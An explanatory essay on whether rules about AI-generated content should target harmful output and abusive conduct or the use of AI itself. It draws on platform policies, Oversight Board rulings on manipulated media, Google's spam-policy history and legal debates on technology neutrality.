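# Whether rules on AI-generated content should target abuse or automation

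## What a rule about AI-generated content can target

Generative AI is software that makes new text, images, audio or video on request. Developers train a model on a large amount of existing work until it can plausibly continue a sentence or fill out a picture. A user types an instruction, called a prompt, and gets a finished item within seconds for next to nothing. AI-generated content is whatever such a model makes wholly or mostly by itself. Websites, music services, journals and legislatures now write rules about it and must decide what those rules forbid. A rule can forbid harmful, deceptive or worthless material, whoever or whatever made it, or it can single out material because a machine made it. The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse because they overlap considerably, but each applies to some people the other does not.

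The choice has become urgent because AI-generated content is now cheap to produce. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the known errors of AI detectors. It estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised, up from close to zero before 2022. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing in 2025. For about two-thirds of them, the top twenty results included at least one site whose text came mostly from a model.

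Feeds and submission queues have also filled with AI-generated or AI-assisted work. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, classed nearly 60 percent of the videos that TikTok showed to a new account as "AI slop" (slang for low-grade machine output), against roughly 21 percent on YouTube Shorts, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. The French music service Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by June 2026, more than half of all uploads at the peak, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a journal whose submissions rose by 42 percent after the release of ChatGPT, with much of the increase coming from manuscripts that scored high for AI assistance.

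### Four possible targets

Some rules target the output itself, whether text, picture or song. A dangerous medical falsehood or a racist cartoon breaks such a rule no matter who made it. Many platforms have dealt with AI by extending such rules to cover it. TikTok, for instance, acts against content that violates its guidelines "regardless of whether it was altered with AI", according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the policies of 40 social media platforms.

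Other rules target conduct, meaning what a person does with the material. The classic example is spam, which is unwanted material that someone sends or posts in bulk for their own gain. The offence is sending a million advertising messages, any one of which may be innocent. Deceiving people about who is speaking and secretly coordinating many accounts are also forms of conduct. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reported in 2025 that the music service had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks within a year while still allowing musicians to work with AI.

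A bot is an account or program that posts or acts with little or no human involvement in each action. It does not need generative AI. For example, a bot can publish the local temperature every hour by filling one number into a fixed sentence. A person can also copy text from a chatbot and post it by hand. Posting and writing can be automated separately, so a rule against automating one will often not cover the other.

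Third, a rule can target the method of production. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, forbids AI-generated answers, even correct ones. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, forbids its users "to draft or revise" a review with a chatbot. Under either rule, a moderator doesn't need to show that the answer was wrong or the review dishonest.

Lawmakers and platforms can also target the tool. Reddit bans links to apps that generate nude images of real people without their consent. According to Gao and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and China's measures on generative AI prohibit services tailored to generating harmful content and require providers to mark what their systems produce. One such mark is a watermark, a pattern that the generator adds by slightly changing pixels or sound, or by statistically favouring some words over others.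 People do not notice the pattern, but a matching program can find it. Providers can also mark content openly with metadata, a note attached to the file that records which tool made it. Neither method helps with a generator that leaves no mark, and a screenshot does not keep the metadata.

An *abuse-based* rule applies to harmful output or abusive conduct, whatever produced it. A *production-based* rule is triggered by the use of AI or automation. Rules about tools can be either kind. The ban on links to "nudifying" apps is abuse-based because the apps are made for abuse, whereas a duty to watermark every generated picture is production-based because it covers even harmless pictures. A rule is *technology-neutral* if it applies in the same way whatever tool someone used.

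Headlines are a poor guide to whether a rule targets abuse or automation. In May 2026 arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, announced a one-year ban that 404 Media reported as a ban for submitting "AI slop". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, explained that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check a language model's output, such as invented references. The rule is abuse-based because it allows authors to use a model and penalizes negligence. It is not entirely technology-neutral, however, because its wording does not cover an author who invents references without a model.

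### Target and sanction

After choosing what a rule targets, an institution must decide what to do about the content it covers. Removal is the harshest common sanction, short of closing the account. With demotion, the item stays online, but the platform recommends it less or not at all. A platform can also stop paying for an item or label it, and an institution with a queue of submissions can cap how much each person submits. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists nearly all these kinds of measures across the big social networks, including TikTok's labels and YouTube's limits on earning money from AI-generated copies of other people's videos.

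Rules against abuse and rules against AI use can each carry harsh or mild sanctions. Yelp removes reviews for AI use alone, while Snap, the company behind Snapchat, only demotes AI content. Under its *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026), wholly AI-generated videos are no longer eligible for recommendation in its short-video feed. Spotify deletes some content for abuse, but Holt (2026) reported in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that the company had also taken 50 million tracks out of its recommendations without necessarily deleting them. Also targeting abuse, YouTube withholds earnings from "repetitive" content under a rule that Michigan Public (2025) noted the company had recently widened. Labels can serve either kind of rule, by disclosing that a model made a picture or by warning that a caption is false.

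Deezer applies both kinds of rule to the same tracks. Its production-based rule demotes every track that it detects as fully AI-generated by excluding it from recommendations. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that this covered more than 42 million tracks by October 2026. Deezer also refuses to pay for fraudulent streams, typically plays by bots that someone has set up to collect royalties. A human guitarist who hired bots would be committing the same fraud. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that fraudulent streams made up 85 percent of all streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025.

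Demotion may also be harsher than it looks. AI-generated tracks account for between 1 and 3 percent of Deezer's streams, or less than half a percent once fraudulent streams are removed. Deezer attributes the low share to excluding these tracks from its recommendations. That is plausible, but most music by unknown uploaders finds few listeners anyway, so the effect of the exclusion is hard to separate from lack of interest.

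Unlike the other sanctions, a volume cap binds everyone in advance and requires no finding of wrongdoing. For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits each author to 20 submissions and permits only one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) gives the example of *The Accounting Review*, a journal that limits each author to eight first-round submissions in 24 months. Both caps respond to pressure that AI has increased, but they apply regardless of how the author wrote the paper.

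### How much AI makes something AI-generated

A production-based rule must separate AI-generated content from other content, but there is no natural place to draw the line because people can hand work over to a model little by little. A student may let a model correct the spelling in an essay, translate it, suggest an outline, write a first draft, or write the whole essay.

Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues examined, nine define AI-generated content, and their definitions differ widely. TikTok's covers images, video and audio "generated or modified by deep- or machine-learning processes". Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing art, reserves the term for pieces where AI does "all or most of the production process". If a painter spends a week on a portrait and then uses an AI tool to remove a smudge from the background, the portrait is AI-generated by TikTok's definition but not by Pixiv's.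 The effect of a definition also depends on the rule that uses it. TikTok requires labels mainly for realistic material, so its wide definition has little effect on the painter. A site that banned everything within the same definition would lose most photographs from modern phones, because their cameras process pictures with machine learning.

When a person did much of the work, "AI-assisted" is the better term. Snap's rule depends on this distinction. It demotes wholly AI-generated videos but continues to recommend those that users have enhanced or edited with Snapchat's own AI tools, with a marker showing that they used those tools. Snap's announcement doesn't mention videos edited with a competitor's tools.

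Researchers face the same choice, and it affects their statistics. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24 percent covers pages with text "generated with or revised by" a model. He and Govindan wanted to exclude writers who only use a model to polish their prose, so they built 328 test sites by having models rewrite human text and checked that their classifier did not label these as machine-written. It mislabeled at most three in any trial. By this narrower standard, 20.9 percent of the sites they sampled from the first seven months of 2026 were mostly machine-written. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the share of polished text, because the first covers pages in all languages, the second covers English-language sites, and He and Govindan consider theirs a lower bound.

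### Five thousand trail pages

A hypothetical website shows how much the two kinds of rule differ. The site earns its money from advertising and has 5,000 pages, one for each hiking trail in a large region. Its owner could fill the pages in four ways.

The owner could pay writers to paraphrase what other hiking sites have published. At ten pages a day, this would take one writer 500 days, or a team of ten writers ten working weeks. A language model could do the same paraphrasing in an afternoon. The owner could also obtain the park authority's records of distances, climbs, surfaces and seasonal closures, which nobody has put into readable form, and use a model to turn them into accurate pages found nowhere else. Or a writer could walk the trails and describe them, which would take nearly fourteen years at a trail a day.

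Suppose a search engine is considering two rules. The production-based rule excludes AI-generated pages. The abuse-based rule excludes pages that are made in bulk to attract search traffic, repeat other sites, and add nothing for the reader. Google's spam policy is roughly the same as the abuse-based rule.

| How the owner fills the site | Production-based rule | Abuse-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paid writers paraphrase other sites | Allowed | Caught |
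| A model paraphrases other sites | Caught | Caught |
| A model turns official data into accurate, original pages | Caught | Allowed |
| A writer walks the trails | Allowed | Allowed |

The rules agree about the site where a model paraphrases and the one whose writer walks the trails, but disagree about the other two. A page paraphrased by paid writers is as useless to a hiker as one paraphrased by a model, yet the production-based rule allows the paid writers' page. It also excludes the only readable account of the official data.

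How much these mistakes matter depends on facts that the example leaves open. If nearly every machine-written trail site were a paraphrase, a production-based rule would seldom remove anything of value. The abuse-based rule is also hard to apply. The paraphrased pages and the pages built on official data might come from the same model and read alike, so a moderator would have to compare them with the rest of the web to learn which ones added something. And the production-based rule exempts the walker's notes only as long as its definition stays narrow. If the walker lets a model tidy them up, a definition as broad as TikTok's, applied to text, would cover them even though they draw on fourteen years of walking.

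### Harmful and low-quality

Suppose now that the model working from official data invents a spring halfway along a desert trail. A hiker who trusts the page may run out of water. One such page is enough to justify removal because, like any dangerous falsehood, it can injure somebody. The number and quality of the site's other pages don't matter.

The paraphrased pages are true, dull and redundant, but they harm nobody beyond wasting half a minute of a reader's time. The case against them therefore usually rests on scarcity. They take up places in search results that better pages could have had, just as weak manuscripts take up referees' time. Unlike the argument about the spring, this one depends on quantity. The case can also rest on what a particular platform is for. Stack Overflow reasons that people who wanted an AI's answer could have asked an AI themselves, so there is little point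 in posting one. Gao and colleagues observe that restrictions of this kind protect a platform's identity and its human creators more than they prevent harm.

Low quality is also harder to define. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers et al. (2026) list three typical features of AI slop: superficial competence, very little effort compared with what the work would otherwise take, and suitability for mass production. They doubt that any formal boundary will separate slop from everything else. AI origin does not identify slop either. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) points out that readers can take human-written text for slop and do not see plenty of AI-generated text that way.

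ICLR's organisers distinguish a paper's correctness, which they call mostly objective though laborious to verify, from its significance, which they call entirely subjective. A conference can act on judgments of significance because its reviewers are there to exercise taste, and authors submit on that understanding. A legislature has no mandate to exercise taste. A search engine can rank a dull page low without accusing its owner of wrongdoing, but a statute that fined the owner would need a definition of dullness that a court could apply.

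## The argument that the method of production is irrelevant

A false report of a spring on a desert trail endangers hikers whether a language model or a careless writer made it up. In *Moderating Synthetic Content*, Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) use comparisons of this kind to argue that social media platforms should apply the same content rules to a post regardless of who or what produced it.

They use four examples. In the first, a user posts a sentence copied from a language model, claiming that Berkeley geologists recommend eating "at least one small rock" every day. An AI summary in Google's search results gave similar advice in May 2024. The second is fake audio, released just before an election, in which a politician and a journalist discuss committing electoral fraud. Slovakia had such a case in September 2023. The third involves sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of a real person)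 of a prominent woman. The fourth is an image, posted during the war in Gaza, of a city under explosions that form a Star of David.

Large platforms already have general rules that might apply to each of these. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes falsehoods that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. X, formerly Twitter, forbids intimate pictures of people who have not consented, including pictures that put a real face on someone else's naked body. Rules on elections and hate speech may cover the audio and the war image. Fisher and colleagues take no view on whether these are good rules. Their claim is that a platform should apply them in the same way to every tool. The argument has five steps:

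1. Platforms moderate content in order to prevent wrongful harm, meaning harm that the person posting had a duty not to cause.
2. Two identical posts have the same effects on an audience that does not know their origin.
3. Origin therefore gives a platform no ground for treating one of them more harshly than the other.
4. Separate rules for AI-generated content leave gaps, unless the platform copies its whole rulebook into them, which is pointless.
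5. A ban on all AI-generated content would need reliable detection and would sacrifice valuable speech.

The word "wrongful" matters because speech can do harm through no fault of the speaker. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone who sensibly condemns a former president's attempt to steal an election, and an unhinged listener who then tries to kill him. The speaker did nothing wrong, so a platform that respects free expression should leave the speech up.

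But if wrongfulness matters, identical effects are not quite enough to justify identical treatment. A user who makes up the advice about rocks may be lying, while one who copies it from a chatbot may believe it. The argument still holds because the two users differ in honesty and care, and people can be careless with any source. Someone who copied the same advice from a crank's pamphlet would be as much at fault as the chatbot user.

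### The looped video of President Biden

The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) shows what can go wrong when a rule depends on the tool used to make the content. The Board is an independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. This ruling concerns a seven-second clip of Joe Biden, then the US president, that a user posted on Facebook in May 2023.

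The original footage came from October 2022, when Biden went to vote with an adult granddaughter voting for the first time. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. Biden placed one above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment of contact so that Biden appeared to be touching her inappropriately. The post added a song with a sexual lyric and a caption calling him "a sick pedophile". Another user reported the post as hate speech, and Meta closed the report without review. On appeal, a human reviewer left the post up, and the user then appealed to the Board.

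Meta's policy on manipulated media did not cover the clip. The policy applied only to videos made or altered with AI that showed people saying things they never said. The clip was made with ordinary editing and showed Biden doing something he had not done. Even an AI-generated version of the scene would not have been covered, because Biden does not speak in it. Meta explained that, when it introduced the rule, it considered videos of false speech the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably.

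On February 5, 2024, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the clip up because it broke no rule, but called the policy incoherent and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created". The Board reasoned that, under the human rights standards Meta has accepted, preventing people from being misled is not in itself a sufficient reason to restrict speech, so Meta had to name a further harm, such as interference with the right to vote. The Board also saw little sense in covering false speech but not false actions, or video but not audio, which can give a listener fewer clues that it is fake. Edits made without AI were more common at the time and not necessarily less misleading, and nobody could reliably tell them apart from AI edits at scale. In the Board's press statement, co-chair Michael McConnell complained that the policy "lets other fake content off the hook". Nearly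 all the experts and commenters the Board consulted agreed that the rule should not depend on the technique used.

The Board recommended that Meta extend the policy to audio, to content showing people doing things they did not do, and to content altered by any method. It also asked Meta to state in a single policy which harms it meant to prevent, and to label manipulated media that breaks no other rule instead of removing it. The Board left photographs out for the time being because users might wrongly trust unlabelled photographs if Meta labelled only a small share of the altered ones.

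The clip is an imperfect test of the argument because its loop was obvious. The majority of the Board thought viewers could easily see the editing, so a technology-neutral version of the policy might well have left the clip up too. A minority would have removed it even under the existing rules, as false evidence of a serious crime. The ruling also does not independently support the philosophical argument, because Fisher and colleagues had sent the Board an earlier version of some of their points, and the Board cited their comment.

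One passage in the ruling even favours rules about how people make content. A moderator has to weigh the evidence for and against a claim to decide whether it is misinformation, but only has to find out how a recording was made to decide whether it is manipulated. The Board thought the second task carried less risk of bias against particular viewpoints. This advantage depends on distinguishing altered recordings from authentic ones, but not AI from other editing software.

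### What Meta changed

In April 2024 Meta announced a new approach. It had agreed to adopt all three recommendations in full, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. Meta now removes a misleading AI fake of someone's speech only if the video breaks another rule, and otherwise may label it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a March 2026 ruling, describes three labels.

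| Label | What triggers it | How Meta applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Signs of AI in an image's metadata, or the user's own disclosure | Automatically |
| High Risk | Digital creation or alteration by any method, with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Only after review by in-house policy staff |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs of AI | Only after review by in-house policy staff |

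The High Risk label follows the Board's 2024 advice, since it depends on the danger of deception and covers any digital technique. AI Info is a disclosure rule based on how content was made, and it applies to harmless pictures as well. So Meta dropped the AI test from its removal rule but added one for labels. None of the three labels automatically reduces a post's distribution, although people who try to reshare a labelled post may see a warning. Meta (2026) also requires users to disclose photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that they have "digitally created or altered", and may penalise those who don't.

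The revised rule covers fakes that the old one missed. In March 2025, after the Philippine authorities had sent former president Rodrigo Duterte to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands, a Facebook user posted footage of a protest in Serbia. Someone had added chants of "Duterte", a patriotic Filipino song and the word "Netherland", so that the crowd seemed to be Duterte's supporters. The post received about 100,000 views. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* held in November 2025 that Meta should have given it the High Risk label, and the Board did not need to find that anyone had used AI. Meta had not applied the label because nobody had passed the post to its policy staff. The Biden clip would probably also go unlabelled today, because it had fewer than 30 views and its obvious loop would make it hard to show a high risk of deception.

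In March 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, which a Facebook page posing as a news outlet had posted during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The video drew more than 700,000 views. The Board found no ground for removing it but held that it should have carried the High Risk AI label. The Board also urged Meta to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. This might look like a change of mind, since it sounds like what Fisher and colleagues oppose.

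The proposed rules would cover labels, disclosure and provenance (the recorded history of a file) and leave removal decisions to the general rules. The Board proposed separate rules because many people who use AI are not trying to deceive anyone, so labelling instructions do not belong in a policy on misinformation. Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, reports in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta declined this recommendation in May 2026, and adds that AI origin alone is not a sufficient reason to restrict expression. The Board therefore still agrees with Fisher and colleagues on removal, but it now attaches more importance to telling users where content came from.

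### Whether separate rules must leave gaps

Meta's old policy is the clearest example of a separate rule with gaps, but Fisher and colleagues find similar gaps on other platforms. X and YouTube had rules against manipulated media that misleads people, but a picture can degrade a religious group without misleading anyone. A cartoon version of the war image, for example, would convey the same insinuation, though nobody would mistake it for a photograph. TikTok had gradually widened its rules on AI fakes, but they still did not cover degrading pictures of this kind. To cover every case, a platform would have to write a second set of rules on hatred, harassment and other abuses just for AI-generated content.

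General rules also have gaps. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Meta could remove the fake election audio under its rule against interference with political processes. But according to the Biden ruling, that rule covers the process of voting, such as where and when to vote, and not claims about candidates. Fake audio of a candidate discussing fraud would probably fall outside it.

Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a gap like the one in the Biden case, this time in a harassment rule. Someone had altered a news interview with a young health campaigner so that she appeared to announce an official post, exercise at a gym, and advise viewers on their diet while eating junk food. Meta left the video up because its general rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults did not cover invented conduct. The Board overturned the decision in September 2026.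 Even with a gap, a general rule at least treats everyone alike, and a platform that closes the gap does so for every technique at once.

The dilemma between gaps and duplication also assumes that a platform must rely entirely on the separate rules. A platform can instead keep its general rules for all content and add a special rule for one kind of AI fake, which can then be incomplete without doing any damage. But the platform needs a reason to treat AI-generated content more harshly than equivalent content made without AI. Fisher and colleagues say that Meta, X and TikTok had no such reason and that their policies were therefore arbitrary. They consider YouTube's approach more defensible because it applied the same threshold, a serious risk of egregious harm, to doctored videos and to other misinformation.

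The charge does not fit X very well. X's policy was to lean towards removal in borderline cases, but it covered "synthetic, manipulated, or out-of-context media", which would include an authentic video with a false description. X was therefore stricter about misleading media than about other misleading posts, whether or not anyone had used AI.

### What a ban would cost

Fisher and colleagues have two objections to banning AI-generated content outright. The first is that platforms cannot reliably detect it, since some generators leave no watermark and people who want to evade the ban will choose those. This objection would weaken if detectors improved. It also applies to compulsory labels, which Fisher and colleagues still endorse as a partial measure.

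The other objection is that a ban would block valuable content even if detection were perfect. People use AI to express themselves, and audiences may enjoy the results or learn from them, as with a readable summary of a long legal document. Fisher and colleagues accept that a ban could be justified if the flow of AI content were overwhelming and a large enough share of it were harmful, but they call that conclusion premature. They do not say how large that share would have to be. Their case against a ban therefore depends partly on how much of the content is harmful, unlike the comparison of identical posts, which would hold whatever the share.

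### When the audience knows

The comparison of identical posts assumes that the audience does not know how either was made. Once people know, they can interpret the same recording differently. If the maker of the fake election audio labels it as AI-generated, listeners may take it as satire. If the platform adds the label later, they may take it as a failed attempt to deceive them. In either case the audio is less likely to mislead voters, and a rule that would have required its removal may no longer apply.

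Labels have a less predictable effect on text, because language models are often right and some readers may trust a sentence more if they know a model wrote it. Fisher and colleagues therefore consider why a person is sharing the text. Someone who posts a chatbot's advice to eat rocks is probably making fun of the chatbot, while someone who passes on a more plausible falsehood may be endorsing it. A label also does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is humiliated even when every viewer knows the video is fake.

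Origin is therefore still relevant to some decisions. Fisher and colleagues leave it out of the rule's wording but let moderators consider it as context when applying the rule, as they do with tone and captions. This position is coherent, but it is more modest than the claim that platforms should ignore technology, and it requires moderators to guess what an audience will understand.

Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) shows how hard it can be to judge intent. An apparently AI-generated video shows a Labour politician welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women". Meta left it up without an informative AI label because it seemed intended as comedy, so viewers who missed the joke had no label to help them. The Oversight Board agreed in May 2026 to review the case.

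The origin of content can also be evidence of a harm other than deception. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, from June 2026, concerns an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user who reported it said it was an AI-generated impersonation of a friend. Meta's rule on intimate images requires some sign that the person shown did not consent, such as a report from that person. The friend had closed her account, and Meta found no such sign. The Board held that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default" and ordered the video's removal.

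Under the ruling, one fact about how a video was made does count against it, namely that someone fabricated the scene. Genuine footage of the same kind could have been consensual. In an earlier decision, the Board had recommended that Meta treat photoshopping and other manipulation of sexual images as the same sign of missing consent. The rule still concerns consent, and fabrication is evidence that nobody gave it. The Board admitted that this presumption may occasionally lead Meta to remove an image that the person shown had agreed to, but it accepted that risk because the harm to victims is severe.

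### Harmless items and accounts without a speaker

One reviewer of the paper by Fisher and colleagues worried that people who see a lot of AI-generated content could form a distorted view of the world, even if each item is harmless. They reply that human-made content can have the same effect. Someone who sees university students only in videos of angry protests will form a distorted view of students, even if every video is authentic. Platforms may well have a duty to choose what they recommend responsibly, but that duty would apply to everything they recommend.

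The reply shows that distortion is not peculiar to AI, but AI may still make the problem larger because machine-made material costs little to produce. The reply also moves the discussion away from identical posts, since a platform concerned with the mix of videos in a feed is no longer judging whether any one of them is harmful.

Fisher and colleagues make an exception for bots. Their defence of AI-generated posts rests partly on the interests of the person who posts them, and when a program posts by itself, no speaker has a claim to free expression. Audiences may still want to see the posts, so a platform has some reason to carry them, but less than it would have for the same words from a person. If the posts are harmful, the platform only has to weigh the audience's interest in seeing them against the interests of those they would hurt. For sexual deepfakes and hateful images, the audience's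 interest is close to nothing. A program also has no duties, so responsibility falls on its builders and on the account's owner, who ought to monitor what it posts.

The concession goes beyond harmful posts. Fisher and colleagues think that people have a weighty interest in dealing with other people, which a platform full of bots would undermine. They therefore consider it reasonable to ban bots, demote them, or allow those that openly declare what they are. They add that these choices concern behaviour on a platform, not what content it permits.

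This keeps the main argument intact but leaves an awkward boundary between people who use AI and bots. Someone who spends an evening working out a poem with a chatbot is clearly a speaker. So, formally, is someone who pastes a thousand chatbot comments into a forum without reading them, though that person has hardly expressed anything. If the audience's wish for human company can justify excluding harmless bots, it seems to count against the thousand comments too. Fisher and colleagues distinguish bots because no human is continually involved in what they post, and by that standard the person pasting comments is closer to a bot than to the person writing the poem.

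### From harmful posts to worthless ones

The argument concerns the removal of harmful items. Many current rules on AI cover other things, such as dull web pages, accounts that post too much, and videos that a platform would rather not recommend. Defending technology-neutral rules for these cases requires further premises.

For low-quality items, one premise of the argument is that scarcity or a platform's purpose can justify acting against material that harms nobody. Another is that an item's worth to its audience does not depend on how it was made. The second premise is plausible for a page of trail distances, since a hiker only needs them to be right. It is false for a student's essay, which is supposed to give the student practice, and doubtful for a restaurant review, which readers value as an account of a meal someone ate.

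A site's freedom to act on these premises depends on what it owes its users. Fisher and colleagues describe two views: that platforms are private companies that may host what they like, and that large platforms have duties to protect free speech because so much public debate takes place on them. They show that their argument can meet the stricter demands of the second view. A specialised site such as Stack Overflow has a weaker duty of this kind, if any, and can more easily exclude AI-written answers as a matter of taste.

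A rule about whole accounts makes sense only if a pattern of behaviour can be abusive even when each post is acceptable, and is equally abusive whether a person or a program carries it out. The Haifa video case offers some support for this. After the Oversight Board questioned Meta about the page, the company disabled the accounts of three administrators. One account misrepresented its owner's identity, another belonged to someone whose previous account Meta had already disabled, and the third had been used to inflate engagement deceptively. None of these findings depended on how the video was made. The Board thought that properly enforcing the rules against such behaviour could have prevented the harm.

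Applying the argument to recommendation requires a premise about what users can demand. If nobody has a right to an audience, a platform may demote a post on grounds that would not justify removing it. The Oversight Board is wary of this reasoning. In the Biden ruling, it warned that demotion seriously damages free expression and criticised Meta for demoting posts without telling users or letting them appeal. A neutral approach also requires the premise that platforms should rank items by what they offer viewers, not by how they were made. Fisher and colleagues only "conjecture" that neutrality has merits here. Snap's demotion of wholly AI-generated videos would conflict with that premise, but not with any of their five steps.

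### Technology neutrality in law

Lawyers were debating technology neutrality well before generative AI. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops distinguished several aims that people had grouped under the term. One is to regulate the effects of technology rather than the technology itself. A second is to avoid favouring some technologies over others or hindering technological development. A third is to write law that is abstract enough to last but clear enough for people to know what it requires.

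A rule can meet one of these aims and miss another. Meta's High Risk label treats AI and older editing software alike, but it applies only to content that was digitally created or altered. A fake confession filmed with a lookalike and an ordinary camera could deceive just as many voters, yet it would seem to fall outside the rule. Fisher and colleagues defend regulating effects, so by their standard even the revised policy is not fully neutral. The policy's disclosure duty, by contrast, is too broad if read literally, because "digitally created or altered" covers a holiday video that a user has brightened.

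Two American scholars have argued against making laws technology-neutral by default. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm defended statutes that name particular technologies. Such a statute stops working well when people move on to new tools, so legislators have to decide again how much power the police should have. A neutral statute can extend old powers to new tools without legislators revisiting the question. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), which deals mainly with copyright, Brad Greenberg objected that neutral wording makes legislators decide how to treat inventions they cannot foresee, and leaves courts to apply those decisions to tools whose drawbacks and benefits nobody has weighed.

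Neither objection refutes the comparison of identical posts. Ohm and Greenberg were concerned with technologies that change what people can do, at what cost and on what scale, while Fisher and colleagues hold these constant and vary only the origin of a single post. But the objections do show that a sound principle about single posts may be a poor guide to drafting a law. They also apply more strongly to legislatures than to platforms, because an outdated statute can stay in force for decades, whereas Meta announced a replacement for its manipulated-media policy two months after the Biden ruling.

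## Spam rules that stopped asking who wrote the text

Google Search once had a rule that appeared to ban content because of how it was produced, and over several years the company rewrote it until the production method no longer mattered. Until April 2022, its guidelines for website owners listed "Automatically generated content" as a forbidden practice, without any condition. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now Says Automatically Generated Content Against Guidelines* (2022) reported that Google lengthened the entry that month to "Automatically generated content intended to manipulate search rankings". A more detailed page behind the list had already included that condition for a couple of years, but an owner who read only the list would have thought that Google banned all automatically generated content.

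Search Engine Land's *Google doesn’t want your AI-generated SEO spam content* reproduces the detailed page, which gave six examples. Four were nonsense text full of search keywords, text disguised by swapping in synonyms, text scraped from news feeds or search results, and passages stitched together from other pages without adding enough value. The other two were defined almost entirely by technique: machine translation that nobody had reviewed, and text from "automated processes, such as Markov chains" (simple programs that choose each word based on the few before it). In April 2022, John Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, put AI-written sites in this category. He declined to say whether Google could tell AI text from human writing.

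### From automation to scale

Ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google (2023) published guidance stating that "appropriate use of AI or automation is not against our guidelines". Google compared AI content to the poor articles people had mass-produced by hand about ten years earlier. It said nobody had thought it should respond by banning human writing, and it had instead adjusted its ranking systems to favour better pages. Google added that automation had long produced useful material, such as sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts.

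The rule still treated automated and human writing differently. Using automation mainly to manipulate rankings was spam, which Google (2023) called "spammy automatically-generated content" in a review of its work against spam in 2022. A company that hired people to do the same thing did not break this rule, although its pages might rank badly and a separate rule covered close copying. Of the two trail sites that paraphrase other hiking sites, only the one using a language model would have broken the rule on automation.

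Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, describes a well-known case from this period. In November 2023, the marketer Jake Ward boasted of an "SEO heist" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting pages to rank well). Ward had exported the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. He claimed 3.6 million visits. By the middle of December, however, Causal was drawing only 190,000 visits, compared with roughly 610,000 at the start of October. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google acted. The old rule fitted this case because Ward had announced the automation himself, which most spammers don't do.

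On March 5, 2024, Google replaced the rule with one against scaled content abuse, which applies "no matter how it's created". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that methods of producing content at scale had become more sophisticated and that "it isn't always clear whether low quality content was created purely through automation". For example, a spammer could have a model write a page and a person edit it, or have a person write it and a model edit it.

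This reason matters because people often defend production-based rules as easier to enforce, arguing that a moderator can establish how someone made a text more easily than whether it is any good. Google found that the method was hard to establish too. Since the old rule already required a manipulative purpose, moderators had to prove automation as well. Dropping that requirement made the rule easier to enforce and also stricter, since it now covered the paid paraphrasers. Although the new rule does not depend on whether AI was used, AI was a large part of the reason for it. A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the March changes directly addressed "low-quality AI-generated content that's designed to attract clicks".

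A year later, Google rewrote its general definition of spam, which had covered "web content" designed to deceive or manipulate, to cover "techniques" used for that purpose. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025), Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison on search, explained that the policies target abusive practices, not types of content.

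Google still has some rules about automation that apply whether or not the content is bad. Its spam policies forbid sending automated queries to Google without permission, because these consume resources. According to Google's guidance on generative AI, its shopping service also requires sellers to mark AI-generated product images in the file's metadata and to label AI-written titles and descriptions.

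### Many pages, a purpose and little value

Google now defines scaled content abuse as creating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, not to help users. It says the practice typically produces large amounts of unoriginal content with little or no value.

The definition gives no number for "many". Rijo notes that Google has never published a page count, publishing rate or ratio that triggers the policy, and that volume alone is not a violation. All four versions of the trail site have 5,000 pages, so counting pages would not distinguish them. "Many" does exclude small cases, so one useless page about one trail isn't scaled content abuse, though Google may still rank it low.

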